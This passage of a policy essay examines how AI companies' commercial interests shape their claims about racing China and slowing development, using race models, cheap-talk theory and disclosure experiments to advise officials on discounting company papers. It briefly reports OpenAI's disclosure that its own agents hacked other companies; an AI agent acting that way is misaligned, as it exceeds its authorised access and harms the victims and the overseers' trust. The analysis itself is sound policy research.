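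The study can't show how large any of these effects are. People unhappy with their funders may have been more willing to talk, and outsiders can't check anonymous accounts. The study also had no comparison group, since all 45 think tanks took the money in question. Analysts might avoid bold disarmament proposals partly because they think governments would ignore them, or because they believe in deterrence.

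*New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, put the findings more strongly than Egeland and Pelopidas did in their own summary of the study. It reported that "nearly all" of the analysts censored themselves, where the researchers had written "most". It also quoted the study's advice to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. In the summary, the researchers say that they value and rely on the work of many of the think tanks they studied. The interviews support that more moderate view, since an analyst who avoids one topic can still do careful work on another.

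Their program at Sciences Po refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and antinuclear campaigners, and the European Research Council paid for the study. Few think tanks could survive on those terms, and nearly all the large donors in nuclear weapons policy are on one side. In the uranium dispute, by contrast, the reactor operators could afford to commission a study against the quota, which gave officials a rival estimate to compare with the miners' claims.

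## How commercial interests relate to claims about racing and cooperation

In the uranium dispute, both industries had money at stake and each was right about part of the problem. Companies have made similar arguments about missiles, alliances, chips and AI models, also with mixed results. The table lists only costs that the author bore or risked beyond those of ordinary lobbying.

| Author | Claim | Commercial gain | Cost to the author | Who else could check | Outcome |
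|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The US must act fast or China will overtake it | Preemption, free training data, permits, government sales | Small conditions, such as compute for universities | China specialists, from public plans | Washington did much of it, but not on copyright |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Closing China's access to chips and models could give a 12-to-24-month lead | Weaker Chinese rivals | Sales lost through its own ban on Chinese-owned customers | Think tanks for compute; hardly anyone for distillation | Tighter rules on remote access; more bills pending |
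| Nvidia, 2025–26 | Selling chips to China keeps it dependent on America | A market it valued at $50 billion a year | Almost none | Prosecutors and chip analysts | Licenses but few sales; smuggling proved real |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, fall 2026 | AI is advancing too fast to control safely | Limits on rivals; permission to coordinate | Paused training and delayed models | Outside evaluators, if the companies let them in | A voluntary accord without a speed limit |
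| Anthropic, Pentagon dispute | Today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons | Perhaps goodwill among customers and staff | Pentagon business | Military testers | Exclusion still in force |
| Lanphier of Convair, 1958 | The CIA was missing most Soviet missile tests | Orders for the Atlas missile | None known | Intelligence agencies, later with satellites | False |
| Jackson of Lockheed Martin, 1990s | NATO should admit new members | Fighter sales | Possibly his job | Anyone, since it was mostly a political judgment | NATO expanded; Poland bought F-16s |
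| Uranium miners, 2018 | Imports endanger national security | A reserved quarter of the market | None known | The Commerce Department | No quota; the worst danger lay in enrichment |
| Reactor operators, 2018 | A quota would close plants and weaken security | Cheaper fuel | An awkward admission that the country needs some mines | The Commerce Department | No quota; dependence on Russia continued |

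Every author stood to gain, but Lanphier was wrong and the miners' figures were mostly sound. Having something to gain is therefore a poor guide to who was right.

### Where AI companies differ from older industries

Weapons makers, miners and AI companies have all pointed to a foreign rival and then recommended something that they sell or that would weaken a competitor. A review by He and Heeks of the literature on an "AI cold war" found critics making this charge against both technology firms and defense contractors. Some AI firms are also defense contractors. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has argued that "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". According to Transformer, Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget.

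Frontier developers depend much less on government orders than defense contractors do. Lockheed sells fighters only to governments, so a greater threat means more sales. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, roughly the company's current daily revenue. Governments can help a frontier developer more by holding back its competitors, approving its data centers and leaving it free to grow than by buying its products. In this respect the developers are closer to the uranium miners, who also wanted the government to change a private market.

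AI companies also publish under their own names, as the miners did. Readers of an Anthropic paper can see that Anthropic wrote it, whereas Symington did not mention Lanphier's employer in his letter to Eisenhower.

A more serious difference is that the developers control the evidence. During the missile gap, the government owned the spy planes and satellites that eventually settled the question, and the Commerce Department could survey the uranium industry. But the early tests of unreleased models and the records on distillation belong to the developers.

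AI companies also warn that their own products are dangerous, which missile makers rarely did. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models such announcements mathematically. A warning lets defenders fix their software, but competitors may also take it as a sign that the company has made progress, and speed up. Companies with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so in the model they stay silent more often.

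Suppose a company's only reward for warning people is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Haotian Ding shows that its voluntary warnings then reduce the overall risk, even though competitors sometimes speed up, because the company would not otherwise find the warnings worthwhile. This guarantee can fail if the company gets another reward, such as a subsidy. Publicity could presumably have the same effect, so if Altman's accusation is right, it matters for safety as well as for Anthropic's reputation.

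### What self-interest predicts

The simplest explanation of these positions is that companies recommend whatever raises their expected profits. This explanation works well when a policy has obvious winners and losers. It correctly predicts that Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and that a competitor of Chinese AI developers opposes those sales. It also predicts that uranium miners and their customers would give the Commerce Department opposite advice, and that OpenAI would ask for preemption and faster permits. Some of this accuracy comes from hindsight, since anyone who works out a company's interests now already knows what it recommended.

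Self-interest does less well in several other cases:

- OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses, but OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused them.
- OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and from liability. In November 2026 Amodei wanted to leave most states free to pass stricter laws and companies open to lawsuits, although Anthropic's leaked draft bill was less generous to the states.
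- Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and neither company changed its advice on exports.
- Amodei went from thinking a slowdown essentially impossible to asking for one within nine months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors who wanted growth.
- OpenAI told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, although the designation hurt a close competitor.

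A selfish motive could explain each of these. Anthropic may have wanted a reputation for principle, and OpenAI may have feared being next. But nobody could have confidently predicted them from the companies' accounts. Self-interest is a good guide to which side a company will take when other people bear the burden, but a much worse guide to when a company changes its mind or why two similar companies disagree.

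The commercial explanation has a bigger problem with claims about racing and slowing down. When OpenAI argued in 2025 that America had to move faster, critics could say it wanted fewer rules. When it asked for common limits in 2026, skeptics said it wanted to buy time. Either suspicion may be correct. But if asking for speed and asking for restraint both count as evidence of greed, neither request helps us judge whether the company is greedy.

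Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the profit motive can lead firms to race or to cooperate. In their model, two firms care only about profit and choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

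An executive who cared only about money could therefore have favored racing in January and pacing in September, if the July breach had raised their estimate of the danger enough. Their motive would have stayed the same, so the change in their belief about risk would explain the reversal. In the middle range, even perfect knowledge of the firms' interests would not be enough to predict what they will do.

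A company's decision to keep building AI does not show that it thinks building is a good idea. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an illustrative calculation in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while the pace that would be best for the three together takes 69 months. These numbers depend heavily on assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than all three would together, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

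Purely selfish developers in Gan's model would therefore want rules that bound everyone and would see little point in holding back alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have acted roughly this way, but sincerely worried developers would do the same.

A narrower version of the hypothesis could at least be tested. It might predict, for example, that companies ask for a slowdown when they have fallen behind. That fits OpenAI, which trailed Anthropic by some measures earlier in 2026, but not Anthropic. The opposite prediction, that leading companies ask for a slowdown to keep their lead, fits only Anthropic.

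### Other explanations of what companies say

Transformer reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and accepts that some advocates of the race argument truly believe it. Sincere belief explains the sacrifices better than greed does, but not why sincere people at Nvidia and Anthropic so reliably believe what suits their employer.

**Recruitment** explains that better. Chhabra favored chip controls before Anthropic hired him, and companies also choose think tanks and lobbyists that already share their views. Founders and investors select themselves, since someone who expects AI to transform the world soon is more likely to start an AI company or, like Aschenbrenner, to invest in the industry. To an outsider, the money looks like the source of a belief that came before it. Recruitment also explains why Nvidia's investment didn't change Anthropic's advice.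 It explains sudden changes such as Amodei's less well, because he was at Anthropic throughout.

Motivated reasoning is the habit of requiring less evidence for convenient conclusions than for inconvenient ones. People who do it are not lying. If it were common at Anthropic, the errors and unsupported numbers in its papers should mostly favor its policies. The evidence from the 2028 paper is mixed. Anthropic gives no calculation for its 12-to-24-month lead, but its figure for Huawei's output was somewhat high, which slightly weakened its own case. Motivated reasoning is most plausible for Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", which Anthropic would find very hard to give up.

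Some AI companies tailor their message to the government in power. Mark Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government, and two years later he warned senators about Chinese competitors. OpenAI's 2025 letter borrowed from the new administration's plans, and Anthropic credits chip controls to "the last three presidential administrations", which avoids offending either party.

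But tailoring explains the presentation of these papers better than their substance. The race argument itself hardly needs tailoring. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these exchanges as signs of a bipartisan framing. The companies' main requests on exports also stayed the same after the change of president. Nvidia opposed Biden's limits and then Trump's, while Anthropic asked both administrations for tight controls.

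These explanations can all be partly true, and their mix probably differs by company. Self-interest is enough to explain almost everything Nvidia says about China. Belief and recruitment probably matter more for Anthropic's views on China, though it is probably too confident about the details because those views are convenient for it. OpenAI's 2025 letter seems to reflect self-interest and tailoring, but it is hard to explain why the company abandoned a training run in September 2026 unless its leaders were worried.

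### Does a larger lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that a long American lead would make companies more careful and China more willing to cooperate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known mathematical model relevant to the first claim, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

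A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. For any safety level *s* that the leader chooses, the follower has two options:

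- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. Since it starts Δ behind, it has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and expects about *s* − Δ.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

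*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The follower would get 0.3 whether it overtakes or lets the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake. If the lead grew to 0.3 and enmity doubled to 0.8 while the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the follower would get only 0.1 by letting the leader win but 0.2 by overtaking. To stay in front, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.375.

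| Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Until the leader reaches full safety, a longer lead makes it safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does.

Much of this supports Anthropic's position. If enmity stays the same, a longer lead always reduces the danger until the leader is completely safe, and the danger is greatest when competitors are nearly equal. Amodei reasons similarly in his September essay. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead.

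A rough conversion into months makes the potential benefit of a longer lead look large. Giving up all precautions raises a team's score by 1, so Δ is the lead as a fraction of the time that full precautions would take. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety. If full precautions take 18 months, the midpoint of that range, the present lead of six to nine months is a Δ of 0.33 to 0.5, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would be a Δ of 0.67 to 1.33. At an enmity of 0.8, the longer lead would raise the leader's safety level from 0.42–0.63 to 0.83–1. But if full precautions took only three months, the present lead would already be long enough for the leader to take them all.

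Critics of Anthropic can point to *e*, the model's measure of enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the follower's. American safety in this model therefore depends on how Beijing would feel about an American victory. According to Transformer, Amodei's 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies would share the benefits with authoritarian countries only if they became liberal democracies, and they would otherwise face a superior AI-enhanced military. A Communist Party leader who took this seriously might consider an American victory about as bad as a disaster.

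Enmity also depends on how bad people expect a disaster to be, because the model measures a rival's success on a scale between disaster and one's own success. A government that thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone should have a low *e* even if it hates its rival, since losing the race would be mild by comparison. Credible warnings about the technology could therefore make the leader safer by convincing the follower of the danger, even if the leader's lead didn't grow.

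When the model has more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the best and the second best, which are both American at present. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so Δ is close to zero and holding China back would not change it. Anthropic's argument works only if American developers are much less hostile to each other than to China, or if they agree to slow down together.

Jeffrey Ding cites the same paper against Anthropic in ChinAI, but the passage he quotes is about what happens when more teams join a race in which each knows only its own capability. A different part of the paper addresses the length of the lead, and it is more favorable to Anthropic.

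### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified. The race happens only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, the model can't address questions about observing competitors and coordinating over time. A disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, and only the winner can cause one. The lead and enmity are fixed in advance, so a policy can't change one by changing the other. The teams also can't sign an agreement or attack each other.

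Allowing firms to react over time can reverse the 2013 model's result that disaster is less likely when capabilities are unknown. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and about 67% if every team knows them all. That would be a reason for companies to keep quiet about their progress. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a big lead before its rival notices. Their result is more relevant to a lasting slowdown, in which each developer needs to know whether the others are cheating.

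These models give little support to Anthropic's second claim, that a long lead would make China more cooperative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two countries that each either race toward superintelligence or pause. (Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.) If the countries are nearly equal and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause, but the one behind may keep racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's slower-paced equilibrium, too, a firm that is behind always races to catch up.

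One experiment provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but increased the risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely, and those who had fallen behind took more risks. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the predictions they registered in advance failed. The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

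A lead probably gives the country in front room to be careful, but it may also make the country behind more reckless. Anthropic wants to deny China chips partly because a reckless rival with little compute can do less damage. This is a sensible argument for containing China, but it is not evidence that China would cooperate.

### Could the race argument make itself true?

The race argument could increase enmity if leaders in both countries come to believe that whichever builds AGI first will dominate the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also take time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy. Officials might eventually accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

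In a 2017 sales pitch, Altman warned Americans about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that seems not to have existed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Nothing shows that Altman's claim led to the recommendation, but Chinese officials who read the recommendation would have had better grounds for alarm than Altman had given Americans.

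China's response so far has been fairly mild. Its cautious five-year plan came out in March 2026, eight months after Washington announced that it was in a race for global dominance. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treats as proof that the US must not stop. But the announcement could also be a response to American spending. Like the claim that greed explains everything, the idea of a self-fulfilling race is hard to disprove, since any Chinese investment can count as evidence for it. It would be better evidence if China sharply changed its policy soon after an American escalation and Chinese officials gave the escalation as their reason.

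The effect is easier to see inside the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies, "being run against each other". These companies respond to one another quickly. OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. In the racing experiment, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

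Fear of China has also helped remove restraints on that domestic race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how President Trump rescinded Biden's safety reporting requirements as one of his first acts in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind them. American companies gained more freedom to race each other because of a Chinese model that even OpenAI did not rate above the American ones.

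A very long American lead might be dangerous in a different way. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming lead could look to them "like a closing window". None of the racing models discussed here includes an attack by the follower on the leader. If such an attack is a serious possibility, the most dangerous time could be while the US is still building the long lead that Anthropic recommends.

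The US competes with China on AI whether or not companies talk about it, and it needs good cyber defenses and protection against theft either way. But companies can describe a competitor without claiming that whoever reaches AGI first will rule the world. This is the strongest version of the claim, and it has the least evidence behind it and is the most likely to persuade Beijing that it must not lose.

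## How policymakers can discount and use company strategy papers

*Discounting* a claim means giving it less weight because its author would have reason to make it even if it were false. Some readers do this badly, either rejecting anything that suits the company saying it or noting the company's interest and then believing the claim anyway. Probability theory is a better guide, and economists have worked out how much useful information a biased adviser can still convey.

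### How far should a warning change an official's mind?

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that China is or isn't about to overtake the United States in AI. A company then warns that it is. The warning helps the company's business, so it would issue it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

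P(true | warning) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

If a company warns of danger in 95 of 100 dangerous situations and in 80 of 100 safe ones, only 95 of its 175 warnings are right. An official learns almost nothing from such a warning, because it raises the probability of danger only from 50% to about 54%.

A warning that costs the company sales or invites regulation is much stronger evidence than one that serves its interests. Suppose the company would issue such a warning with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. In 200 situations, half of them involving a real danger, it would issue 50 correct warnings and five false ones, so a warning should raise the official's belief from 0.5 to 0.91. The company would still keep quiet about half the real dangers. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies was roughly this kind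 of warning. Hardly any company would invent such a story about itself, although the victims might have revealed it anyway.

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the official should move. It is about 1.2 in the first case and 10 in the second. A ratio near 1 leaves an estimate almost unchanged, so someone who already put the danger at 0.9 on other evidence should still put it at about 0.91 after hearing from the first company. A self-serving claim should lower the estimate only if the company was more likely to make it when it was false, which is rare. Silence can also be evidence. If a company that nearly always warns says nothing, the official's estimate should fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

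Warnings from five companies with the same interest provide less than five times the evidence of one warning. If each company were like the first and decided independently whether to issue a warning, five warnings would raise the official's belief to 0.70. Warnings from companies that read each other's papers and want the same policy would raise it less.

An official can estimate these probabilities by asking what the company would probably have published if the claim were false, and by checking how its earlier claims turned out.

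### What a biased adviser can still communicate

The calculation above treats a company's habits as fixed, but companies choose their words knowing how officials will read them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this problem for an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a slightly different outcome. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), written for an MIT course, works through a simple case.

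Let θ be how urgently the government needs to act, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as possible), with every value equally likely. Only the company knows θ. The official chooses a response *a* and wants it to equal θ, so the official's loss is (*a* − θ)². The company always wants a somewhat stronger response, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, so its loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². What the company says doesn't directly change either loss, nobody can check it, and both sides know *b*.

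Exact reports can't remain honest. If the official believed every number, a company with a bias of 0.1 that saw an urgency of 0.4 would report 0.5. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more. Vague messages can remain honest, because a company could exaggerate only by choosing a much stronger message, which may produce a bigger response than even the company wants.

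Suppose there are only two messages, "not urgent" for values below a cutoff *x* and "urgent" for values above it. The official responds to each with the middle of its range, *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. For the company to be honest, it must be indifferent between the messages at the cutoff, so the response it wants there has to lie exactly halfway between the two:

*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

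With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The company says "urgent" about everything above that, from a moderate concern to an emergency, and the official responds with 0.65 each time. "Not urgent" is more informative because it narrows the possibilities to between 0 and 0.3. A third believable message would require a bias below about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0, so the company always says "urgent" and the official learns nothing from it.

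A biased company also hurts itself. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041. If it could prove the exact value of θ, the official would respond correctly and the company's loss would be 0.01. A company with good evidence therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check that evidence, even though it wants a stronger response than the evidence supports.

Wolitzky also describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer will take at most one and can't believe any claim that both are excellent. But the seller can credibly say which is better, since either sale earns the same amount. In his example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both sides better off. Officials can similarly ask companies for rankings. A developer's statement that data centers urgently need help gives officials little information, but the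 developer may be believable about whether transformers or transmission lines are the worse bottleneck. The ranking is no longer credible if the company has even a small stake in the order.

The model makes the official's task look easier than it is, because real officials don't know *b*. They have to estimate it from what the company sells and whom it competes with.

### Hearing from companies that disagree

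An official could also listen to several companies with different interests, as courts listen to opposing parties. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies this approach when the decision maker can verify what the parties say, so they can hide facts but can't invent them. An official who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need competing advisers, because if a company doesn't prove a favorable claim that it could easily prove if true, the official can assume the truth is unfavorable. For an official without that knowledge, competition generally isn't enough, but it helps much more if the parties' interests are sharply opposed.

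Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure. Whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the decision maker to know it. The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic partly meets this condition, because Anthropic has strong reason to publicize proof of chip smuggling, as Nvidia does for proof that the controls are helping Huawei.

Both companies benefit from the importance that most people in Washington attach to AI as a source of national power, so neither has much reason to look for evidence that it will matter less. The best-known objection to that belief came from an academic, Jeffrey Ding. The condition also fails when all the companies want the same thing, such as faster data center permits, or when the party with the most to say barely exists, like the American enrichment industry during the uranium dispute.

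Splitting the difference between two companies can also be a mistake, because it gives each a reason to start from a more extreme position. It would be better to penalize both when they disagree. Wolitzky shows that two advisers will tell the truth if contradicting each other leads to something neither wants. A government could, for example, order an expensive audit whenever a chipmaker and its customers give conflicting accounts of where the chips went. This only works if the companies can't agree on a story beforehand.

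### Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether people are better off knowing about a conflict, using 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University.

Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Before guessing, they received advice from another student who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. In one of the three groups, advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators were told this in only one of them.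 The advisors also made private estimates and earned money for accurate ones.

| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

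Advisors exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain suggests that they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been given a fair warning, and that they may have inflated their advice to offset the skepticism they expected. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more on average, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned less, though the drop in earnings fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

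The experiment was flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses and each estimator kept the same advisor for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

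Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same harmful effect with 97 pairs of people who estimated the number of filled dots in a grid. Advisors exaggerated by 29 dots on average when their conflict was secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it. But disclosure helped when advisors could turn the conflict down. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the payment scheme that rewarded bad advice, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

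Other researchers have found that disclosure works if people can punish bad advice, as in an experiment by Church and Kuang (2009), *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that anyone in this experiment who chose to punish a bad advisor could do so, whereas in real life it is hard to tell biased advice from bad luck. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits national security especially well. For example, if China hasn't overtaken the United States by 2030, OpenAI can say this is because Washington took its advice in time.

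None of these experiments involved officials, who have more time than students and usually know what a company sells. They still suggest where disclosure would be most useful. Anthropic can't stop having an interest in AI policy, so a note disclosing that may change little. But Anthropic can decide whether to fund a think tank that will judge its proposals, or whether employees with large shareholdings should write its estimates of China's progress. It might decide differently if it had to disclose these choices.

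### What companies tell regulators

Much of the evidence on AI companies' influence comes from interviews and counts, which describe what companies do better than they measure whether it works. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly from think tanks, universities and Congress. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and information management, such as withholding facts about models, in 9. Some said companies told policymakers that the US had to avoid regulation to win an arms race with China.

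A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows far more and can always produce new numbers. Yet most of the experts interviewed didn't think the industry had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules or none than about rules that would keep out competitors. The interviews excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and took place before most of the disputes over chips and frontier models.

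In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 signs of influence in 100 news articles. The most common justifications included "national interest" and the complaint that regulation stifles innovation. Their definition of capture is broad and includes disputed readings of copyright and privacy law, and they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

Companies do not seem to win mainly by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, since their written comments contain fewer citations than those from other organizations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that people and organizations had sent to federal agencies about 40 AI policies. It used language models to extract every citation, with samples checked by hand. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society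 groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Organizations of all kinds cited their own work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. An official who checks whether Anthropic cites itself should therefore check whether its critics do too.

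Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as advocates, relying on their status and experience more than on outside evidence. That is plausible, but a citation count can't distinguish an empty assertion from a valuable fact that only the company knows, such as the details of an attack on its own servers. The study also leaves out lobbying, private meetings and draft bills, and it doesn't measure whether citations persuade agencies. The narrower practical lesson is that agencies need a way to decide when to take companies' word, because companies often ask them to.

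### A procedure for reading a company's paper

An official should first separate the paper's claims by kind, because companies mix different kinds in the same paragraph. Anthropic's 2028 paper, for instance, goes from chip counts to a predicted lead of 12 to 24 months and then to a list of laws, and a reader who has checked the chip counts may accept the rest too easily.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who knows best | How to treat it |
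|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact | How many fake accounts used Claude | The company | Ask to see the records |
| Forecast | Transformative AI will arrive by 2028 | Nobody | Compare it with independent forecasts and with the company's past ones |
| Judgment about a foreign state | China is determined to overtake the US by 2030 | Intelligence agencies and China specialists | Give the company's opinion no special weight |
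| Recommendation | Sell chips to China, or stop selling them | Depends on the government's aims | Ask whether it would make sense if the company gained nothing |

When a claim rests on private facts, the official should next demand the underlying data, which a company can show to an agency in confidence. If the company refuses, the official should give the claim less weight but not dismiss it, because the company may be protecting customers' privacy or a trade secret. The best compromise is probably METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which let METR tell readers how much was missing.

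Independent measurement is better still, as satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites showed. CAISI already tests Chinese models, so officials needn't rely on American developers to learn how good those models are. The government has no comparable source for how many restricted chips are in China or how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies. Finding out would cost far less than basing a decade of export policy on a wrong number.

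Officials should then compare the paper with what the company tells investors. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration statement, even if it made them honestly. That liability does not extend to policy papers. Specific figures in a filing, such as revenue, commitments and the share of sales from one country, deserve more trust than the filing's general warnings. Nvidia's accounts, for example, gave little support for its claim that lost sales in China would slow its research. OpenAI publishes no such filing, so an agency would have to ask it for the same figures.

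The last step is to require a statement of the company's stakes with each submission. A good statement would estimate how each recommendation would change the company's sales and costs, and which competitors it would hurt. Admitting only that the company "may benefit" would be nearly useless. The statement should also list payments to think tanks, trade associations and outside experts who support the proposal. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes an article by 17 researchers who wanted AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had for-profit ties that the article didn't mention.

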